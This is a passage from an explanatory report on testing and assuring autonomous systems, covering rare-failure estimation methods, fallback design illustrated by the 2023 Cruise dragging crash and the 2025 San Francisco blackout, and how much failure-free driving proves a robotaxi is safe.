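The 18% for ACAS X measures how often the search succeeded from dangerous starting positions, and does not directly indicate how often planes nearly collide. The difference is even clearer in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026), in which a program took over one vehicle in simulated Hong Kong traffic and caused collisions in 85% of its searches. There were no collisions when the same vehicle drove normally.

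Searches tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). A count of failures can also mislead, because many of them may be near-duplicates. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a driving test that produced 52 accidents, only four of which were meaningfully different. The other 48 repeated those four with changes that should not have affected the tested car, such as an extra vehicle in an irrelevant place.

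Li, Sifakis and colleagues also object that many simulated crashes are not the tested car's fault. In one set of 192 accidents, other vehicles caused 151. They would exclude such cases, and their definition of normal conditions assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules. That assumption goes too far for a life-critical system, because it would exclude a test with a pedestrian like Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. It is better to exclude only crashes that the car could not have avoided by any safe manoeuvre, a filter they also use. This removes crashes in which another car swerves at the last moment but keeps those in which a good driver would have seen a jaywalker in time.

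Li, Sifakis and colleagues most strongly criticize some studies for reporting a failure rate or a weighted failure score without any evidence that it reflects the real world. They single out the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of self-driving programs in a simulator. It adds up failures from easy, hard and abnormal tests without relating the mix to how often such situations occur on roads. A program could therefore rise in the ranking by improving in situations that rarely occur.

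Running only the hardest cases can miss failures, because learned systems that pass them often fail some easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found this by taking junctions and lane changes that a driving program had handled safely and making them easier, for instance by moving the other cars further away. All four of the programs that use a neural network from camera to steering had accidents in some of the easier versions, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests for the affected kinds of manoeuvre. Only one of the four more conventional programs had such accidents. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) therefore recommends spreading tests evenly over all conditions when the hardest ones expose no failures.

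### Measuring a one-in-a-million failure

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw conditions at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and count the failures. If the true rate is *p* and testers run *N* landings, they expect *Np* failures. Chance typically shifts the count by about √(*Np*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*Np*). An error of 10% therefore requires 100 failures, which takes 100 million landings if one in a million fails. With that many landings, the estimate falls within 10% of the true rate only about two times in three. Getting that close 19 times in 20 would take nearly 400 million landings.

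A fast simulator can complete 100 million runs, but a detailed one is often too slow. The simulated robot arm in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took about 83 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer about 260 years.

**Importance sampling** reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. Suppose the drone meets dense fog on one landing in 10,000 and strikes someone on 1% of those landings, or one landing in a million overall. Testers run 20,000 landings, half of them in dense fog, and see about 100 failures. Because fog is 5,000 times as common in the tests as in real use, each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one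 in a million, with an error of about 10%. Plain random testing would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

If condition *x* occurs in real use with probability *p*(*x*) and testers choose it with probability *q*(*x*), each failure under *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures.

This works only if the testers have found the dangerous conditions. Suppose the drone also fails on one clear-air landing in 100,000, for a reason nobody suspects. The 10,000 clear-air runs have a 90% chance of showing no failure. The testers would then report a failure rate of one in a million, with an error of 10%, when the true rate is about eleven in a million.

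*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes a way to reduce this danger. Testers first train a quick stand-in model to predict where safe conditions become unsafe, and use it to choose further tests near that boundary. They then draw some runs from the dangerous region and some from ordinary operation, in case the stand-in is wrong. The results give an upper limit on the failure rate with, for example, 99.9% confidence. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a small drone, this method gave tighter limits than random testing. DNV stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator is faithful and the assumed frequency of each condition is right.

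**Subset simulation** can start without knowing where the dangerous region is. It divides the rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Testers run 1,000 random landings and record how close the rotors came to a person. They keep the closest 100. If all of these came within four metres, the chance of coming that close is about one in ten.
2. They change each of the 100 landings slightly, perhaps with a little more wind or with the person half a metre to the left. If the changed landing still comes within four metres, it can replace the old one, under a rule that keeps unusual conditions as rare as they are in reality. Otherwise the old landing counts again. They continue until they have 1,000 landings within four metres.
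3. They keep the closest 100 of these, which might all be within two and a half metres, and repeat the process until the rotors touch someone.

If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, their combined probability is one in a million. The first step takes 1,000 runs and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500 runs, compared with 100 million for random testing. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a failure ten times rarer adds one more step, whereas random testing would need ten times as many runs.

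The estimate is much rougher, though. Each step has an error of about 9%, and six of them would combine to 23% if all the landings were independent. But they aren't independent, because each one is a slightly changed copy of another. If four landings carry as much information as one independent landing, the overall error rises to about 43%. Reducing it to 10% would take roughly 100,000 runs, still a thousand times fewer than random testing needs.

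The copies can also get stuck on one kind of failure. Suppose the drone can strike people either in gusts or in fog, but the closest landings in the first steps all involve gusts. The later steps will then explore only gusts, and the estimate will leave out failures in fog. To prevent this, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) keep samples from several directions at every step in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, and illustrate the method on numerical examples. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead combines subset simulation with importance sampling.

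### What one carmaker made of the research

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, discussed 17 studies with 21 practitioners at a large car company. The company already used techniques similar to subset simulation. The practitioners' main complaint was that such techniques work less well as the number of variables grows, and a realistic traffic scene has a great many, such as the position and speed of every vehicle.

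They thought highly of a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, given how fast it can brake and accelerate, and tests the car in that situation. They were less convinced by two search methods that rewarded any broken requirement, such as speeding, because the resulting scenes might never occur. They also doubted that a camera would ever record the tiny pixel changes that one method used to mislead a driving program. A test with specially patterned T-shirts seemed relevant to them because they had seen clothing colours make a system miss pedestrians. AAA found a similar problem with high-visibility clothing at night.

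Several methods needed so many linked programs that the company could not easily fit them into its own tools. Sixteen of the 17 studies were about generating dangerous scenes, and one dealt with how to show that testing was complete. This is one company's view, but it suggests that researchers have made more progress on finding failures than on deciding when to stop testing.

Five of the company's practitioners also rated 12 open questions by importance and urgency. The question of how to check that a simulator is credible ranked third, with 4.2 out of 5, behind two questions about testing systems that run on a single neural network.

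### From the simulator to the real machine

Adaptive stress testing, importance sampling and subset simulation all depend on a model of how often each disturbance occurs. If the model assumes dense fog on one landing in 10,000 but it actually occurs on three, the drone's true failure rate is three in a million, and no number of simulated landings will reveal the mistake. The developers have to measure the weather where the drone will fly.

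The simulator can also misrepresent the system and the people around it. The ACAS X tests simulated perfect sensors, which may have hidden some failures. Other failures were probably less likely in real flights than in the simulator, because it left out the effect of an early warning. Real pilots get this warning of nearby traffic before any instruction to climb or descend, and it makes sudden manoeuvres towards another plane rarer.

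One way to narrow the gap is to connect the drone's real flight computer to simulated sensors, so that at least the computer's delays and faults are real. Another is to repeat some simulated landings outdoors with a dummy. These should include landings that went well in the simulator, because repeating only the failures will reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed.

Parashar and colleagues use a few tests of the target system to correct many cheap ones. Suppose the drone passes a dummy at an average of 1.5 metres in ten outdoor tests, and at 2.0 metres in simulations of the same ten. In 1,000 further simulations of similar landings the average is 1.8 metres. The ten simulated landings were therefore 0.2 metres too generous compared with the larger set, and if the simulator tracks reality closely, a better estimate for the real drone is 1.5 − 0.2, or 1.3 metres. If it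 tracks reality less closely, testers apply only part of the correction:

estimate = real average + β × (average of all further simulations − average of the matched simulations)

The factor β depends on how strongly simulated and real results correlate. Parashar and colleagues apply this to small groups of similar scenes, using a learned model in place of most real tests. They then choose the next real tests where failure looks likely and few tests have been done. At best, they found twice as many failures as other methods did with the same number of tests. Of their four "real" systems, two were more detailed simulators, one was a four-legged robot, and one was a set of photographs from real roads.

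The benefit depended on how good the simulated tests were. For the road photographs, the correlation between the real pictures and computer-made copies was about 0.5, and using the copies raised the share of failures that the learned model recognised from 18% to 49%. In a driving task where the correlation was only about 0.15 among the failures, the simulated tests hardly helped. Testers can find out how good their simulated tests are only by running some tests on the real machine. They need to run these in the conditions where the machine is likely to fail, because a simulator that is accurate in clear air may still be wrong about fog.

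## How should a system behave when a part or an input fails?

Even after thorough testing, cameras will sometimes freeze or fog will come in while a delivery drone is over someone's lawn. The drone's response in the next few seconds often determines whether anyone gets hurt. Engineers design this response in advance, and it needs at least as much testing as normal behaviour because it runs rarely and in bad conditions.

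### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

A system is *fail-safe* if a failure puts it into a state where it can do no harm. When a factory robot loses power, brakes clamp its joints and hold the arm still, so production stops but nobody is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the similar example of a train that stops when it fails.

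An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which its flight controls can shut down. If they stop working, it crashes, so they have to be *fail-operational*, which means they keep working after a failure until the crew has landed, usually because a spare takes over. The spare adds expense and weight, and it helps only if the event that disables the original cannot also disable the spare.

*Gradual degradation* lies between the two. The system gives up speed or functions step by step as more of it fails. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, defined five degraded states for its cars. Cruise (2024) filed them with a California regulator as part of a crash review by the engineering firm Exponent:

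| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Finishes the day's work |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows to a stop on the backup system while steering clear of places such as junctions |
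| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As more of a self-driving car's systems fail, it can reach fewer stopping places, so the most badly damaged car may end up in the most dangerous one. Stopping in lane is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous if the car is on a railway crossing. The industry calls the stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not the smallest possible.

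The drone's fallback is to climb away, which requires a working battery. If the charge is low, the drone needs another fallback, such as landing on a flat roof that its makers have marked on the map as empty.

### A few seconds to respond

When a part or an input fails, the system must detect that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, choose a fallback, and then either carry it out or hand over to a person. Each step takes time while the vehicle keeps moving.

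Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, when its forward camera freezes. A lorry is stopped in the car's lane 150 metres ahead. The car's fallback is to sound an alarm and hand over to the person in the driver's seat. The first three times below are invented. The fourth draws on research cited by Exponent, in which most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds but take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night.

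| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the picture has frozen | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Diagnose which part has failed | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Choose to hand over | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Driver responds to the alarm | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Total before anyone is in control | 3.5 s | 105 m |

Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes another 75 metres. The car needs 180 metres in total to stop but has only 150, so it hits the lorry at about 68 km/h.

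The time budget for all four steps is

(distance to the hazard − braking distance) ÷ speed,

or (150 − 75) ÷ 30 = 2.5 seconds. The first three steps use one second, which leaves the driver 1.5 seconds. That is just enough for the easy case, and the research was on people who were already driving. Someone who was reading a message has to look up and work out what is happening first.

This car should therefore brake by itself, using its radar, while sounding the alarm. If the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the decision, the car stops with 39 metres to spare. A lower speed helps even more. At 54 km/h the budget rises from 2.5 seconds to almost nine, because the car covers less ground each second and needs only a quarter of the braking distance.

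A monitor that reacts after a tenth of a second instead of half a second would save time, but it might trigger hard braking for a brief stutter in the picture, with another lorry close behind. Testers therefore need to count false alarms as well as delays. They also need to look at drivers' slow responses, since an average of 1.4 seconds is little use if one driver in ten takes three seconds.

### Guards around the AI

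An *independent guard* is a simpler component that checks the AI's output or limits what it can do. The drone's guard might block any descent outside a ten-metre circle around the delivery address, regardless of the detector's output. It needs a position sensor and a few lines of code that an inspector can read.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with layers of guards, ending in conventional parts that engineers can fully check. The whole system can then be very dependable even if the AI is not. Their reason is that makers of critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't show that, so makers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a learned program. The other approach is to try to make the AI itself trustworthy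 through careful training and automated examination, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most real systems will need some of both.

The main difficulty is that many guards also have to perceive the world. A position sensor cannot keep the drone away from a child. A guard that detects children seems to need a learned program, which may fail in the same fog as the program it guards. The drone's safety monitor often fails this way. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and recommend using different kinds of components and several layers of defence to reduce it.

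Designers can sometimes get round this by giving the guard a simpler check to perform. A laser under the drone could detect anything that sticks up more than ten centimetres from a flat lawn, without having to distinguish a child from a garden chair. But the drone will then not land on many lawns where it would have done no harm. Fog can also scatter the laser beam, so the guard must treat a missing or unclear reading as an obstacle.

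### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

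Exponent's review and Koopman's reconstruction from it give the times:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
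| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. To locate the woman the car had hit, the collision software used tracking data from just before the impact. She was then so close to the car that its laser sensors could pick up only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It was programmed to order an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact.

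The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. Exponent identified the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out the pull-over as programmed, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it pulls over after a side impact.

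The collision software was supposed to protect people when the driving system failed to, yet it depended on that system's data about the road. Two simpler checks worked better. After the Nissan hit the woman, the driving system had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian, but the car still braked because something was in the road ahead, although only a quarter of a second before impact. The check that ended the dragging compared how far the wheels had turned, which requires no data about the road. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. But the check took four seconds to react, and the car took another three to stop.

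Exponent says in its summary that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her, but Koopman cites figures from the same review to argue that braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have prevented the impact. She was 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 metres a second. Stopping from that speed at 8 metres per second squared takes 4.2 metres, so the brakes would have had to take hold within about 0.3 seconds, which is possible for a computer but not for most people. Exponent and Koopman have no such dispute about the car's second movement. Exponent says an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

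The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, but the remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for their advice after any collision. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. He also quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical".

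California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update and said an updated car would have stayed still. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, Cruise has since stopped operating.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road.

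The cars coped for the first few hours, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Around 5 pm there were far more requests than usual, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

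A rough calculation shows how a cautious rule can bring a fleet to a standstill. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 are on duty, 800 cars are out, and each request takes one assistant 30 seconds. The assistants can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, the assistants receive about 76 a minute, and a car rarely waits for a free assistant.

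If each car sent a request after every two minutes of driving in a blackout, the 800 cars would at first send 400 requests a minute, and a queue would form. It would grow until so many cars were waiting that the rest sent only the 140 requests a minute that the staff could answer. Then 280 cars would be driving and 520 standing still, each for nearly four minutes at a time. Doubling the staff would cut the number standing still to 240. Sending requests a fifth as often would remove the queue. No test with a single car would have revealed the problem, because a single car would always have got its answer in half a minute.

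A sudden rise in requests for remote help at dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, so that staff notice it sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars with this instruction "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Whether this is safe depends on how often remote assistants had been preventing mistakes, which Waymo could check in its records of past requests.

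The disabled cars also hindered emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move another Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets. The agency says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

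Cruise's car should have waited for a person before moving, but many of Waymo's cars could have moved without waiting for one. A fixed rule to wait or to move would have prevented one of these episodes and made the other worse. Waiting a few seconds after a collision does little harm and may save a life. Collisions also rarely happen to hundreds of cars at once, whereas dark traffic lights do affect that many.

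### Testing the fallback

Testers can list what each fallback depends on and make those things fail too. Pulling over requires a correct map, climbing away requires battery power, a handover requires an alarm the driver can hear, and remote help requires the phone network. Five fallbacks with six dependencies each give 30 tests, far fewer than all possible pairs of faults. Testers can also insert a wrong diagnosis, such as a side impact when a dummy is lying under the front bumper, to check whether anything later in the chain stops the car.

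These combinations occur. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A car with a flat battery cannot pull over. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

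To test for failures that affect many vehicles at once, testers need to simulate the whole fleet, including its remote staff and central computers. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the San Francisco blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the phone network as well as the power, which might prevent Waymo's new blackout instructions from reaching its cars.

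The people who must respond to a failure need testing too. A fair handover test happens without warning, while the driver or operator is busy with something else and perhaps trusts the system too much after months without trouble. It also covers what people do after they take over. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear the collision almost at once, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at the company called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team still classified it as minor.

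San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with more demanding requirements for larger fleets. They also want companies to test the plans with the city in discussion exercises and, if a city asks, on the road. Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars at the city hearing, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Without that figure, the city cannot repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

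In May 2026 staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport in the state, asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and procedures, and in August the staff approved its expansion to more of the state. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) also rejects a protest from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the blackout and feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. The staff found the protest outside their authority because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

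Waymo has since used a fallback that does not depend on reacting within seconds. In November 2026 it announced a pause in Bay Area rides ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping early lets staff bring the cars in while traffic lights and the phone network still work, but it helps only with problems that can be forecast.

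## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe enough?

How much a failure-free record proves about safety depends on its length and on how rare the failure has to be. A delivery drone that strikes someone once in 2,000 landings, on average, has a 61% chance of making 1,000 landings without striking anyone, so 1,000 clean landings are weak evidence that a drone strikes people less often than that.

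### The rule of three

Suppose each landing has the same chance *p* of striking someone, and no landing affects another. The chance of *n* landings without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* = 3 and

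*p* = 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean landings, the upper limit on the rate of striking someone is therefore 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company making 10,000 deliveries a day would strike 30 people a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 landings are too few to show that.

The limit is called a 95% upper confidence bound. The probability that the drone's failure rate is below it may not be 95%, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the drone beforehand. The rule assumes that the landings are independent and resemble those in real use. A thousand landings on one lawn on a calm afternoon are much weaker evidence than a thousand in different gardens and weather.

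### Matching human drivers

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Less serious events need fewer miles because they are more common:

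| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for some failures. It gives how far a car that really is 20% better must drive for the test to have an 80% chance of showing it.

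A test that allowed no deaths would fail many safe cars. Over 275 million miles, a car exactly as safe as the average driver would average three deaths and have a 5% chance of none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. One death in the test raises the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles, but it does not prove that the car is dangerous.

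The human death rate also changes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles by 2024. At that rate, the failure-free distance needed falls from 275 million miles to 250 million.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much stricter target for its most critical equipment, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the target looks reasonable.

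By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years. Even 4,488 machines, as many as were in Waymo's robotaxi fleet in November 2026, would need 76 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour. On average, a single copy of such a system would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for 114 years before one of them failed.

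They also asked whether testers could show that a system is safe enough sooner by repairing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between about 40,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6 times, but this took almost 12 times as much testing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

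Both pairs concluded that testing alone cannot establish such rates for complex software. Adding a second, separately written program does not solve the problem, because the two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

The conclusion applies less strongly to some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has to respond only once a day, and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He adds that where it can be measured, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

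In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that one numerical limit holds for all systems. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is right. If the marking program overlooks a certain kind of failure, more runs will not reveal it.

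When the evidence falls short, they see three honest choices: deploy the system with limited confidence, not deploy it, or openly accept a less strict target, at least at first. Accepting a less strict target is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to overstating technical evidence to avoid making that decision.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before testing a system, engineers usually have evidence from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics uses this evidence to set an initial degree of belief that the system is safe, then updates that belief with the test results.

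Littlewood and Strigini found that failure-free testing often adds little to the case that a system is safe enough. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, *t* hours without a failure give only a 50% chance of another *t* hours without one. An assessor who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed that claim before the test. A good record with earlier products does not justify such a strong belief. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12.

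*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids having to invent a detailed starting belief. The assessor commits to one statement that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement. If the car meets the target, it only just does, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible. If it misses the target, it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. After *n* miles without a death,

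new odds = old odds × e^((*h* − *q*)*n*),

where *h* is the human death rate per mile, *q* is a tenth of it, and the odds are those of the car being at least as safe as a human driver. Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1.

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

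An assessor whose earlier evidence gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than the target needs 76 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. One who starts with only 50% confidence needs more miles than the rule of three requires. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the assessor with 90% confidence still needs 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years for one machine.

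So the method helps with safety targets like those for human driving, but hardly at all with those for aviation. Its result also depends on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that claims that accidents are sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong, despite intensive and expensive analyses. An assessor should therefore hesitate to start at 90% just because a developer's own analysis looks convincing.

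### Large fleets and minor crashes

A large fleet collects miles quickly. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, a rate that reaches 275 million miles in under three years, but the public bears the risk while the company collects the evidence. That mileage is also far short of the aviation target, because 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour is only 11 million hours.

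A fleet's miles are also not fully independent. All the cars run the same software, so one unusual event can affect hundreds of them at once, as the San Francisco power cut did.

Less severe events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can show within a few million miles that it injures fewer people than human drivers do. Inferring that it also kills fewer requires assuming that its ratio of deaths to injuries is the same as theirs. A car that never bumps anyone in a car park but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at full speed would cause few injuries but many deaths. Waymo's own figures show that the mix of severities can differ, in its case for the better. About 1.6% of its injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers.

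### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the places where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit while in traffic, regardless of who was at fault.

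Waymo shows its statistical uncertainty as error bars on graphs. The counts and intervals below are worked out from its published percentages and differences, treating the human rate as exact:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
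| A serious injury or a death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account only for chance, not for possible errors in the comparison itself. Many human drivers' crashes never get reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything understates its advantage.

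The average for human drivers also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with newer vehicles, from 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The study used a method that the insurer Swiss Re developed with Waymo. Nobody has a good estimate of how far sober and attentive people drive, so a similar comparison with them is not possible yet. The main comparison also does not adjust for the time of day.

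Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles, and a 2025 paper covered 56.7 million. Other researchers can check the crash counts against NHTSA's published reports, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage, which the regulator does not require companies to report. Even so, only very large errors could account for the whole of an 82% reduction.

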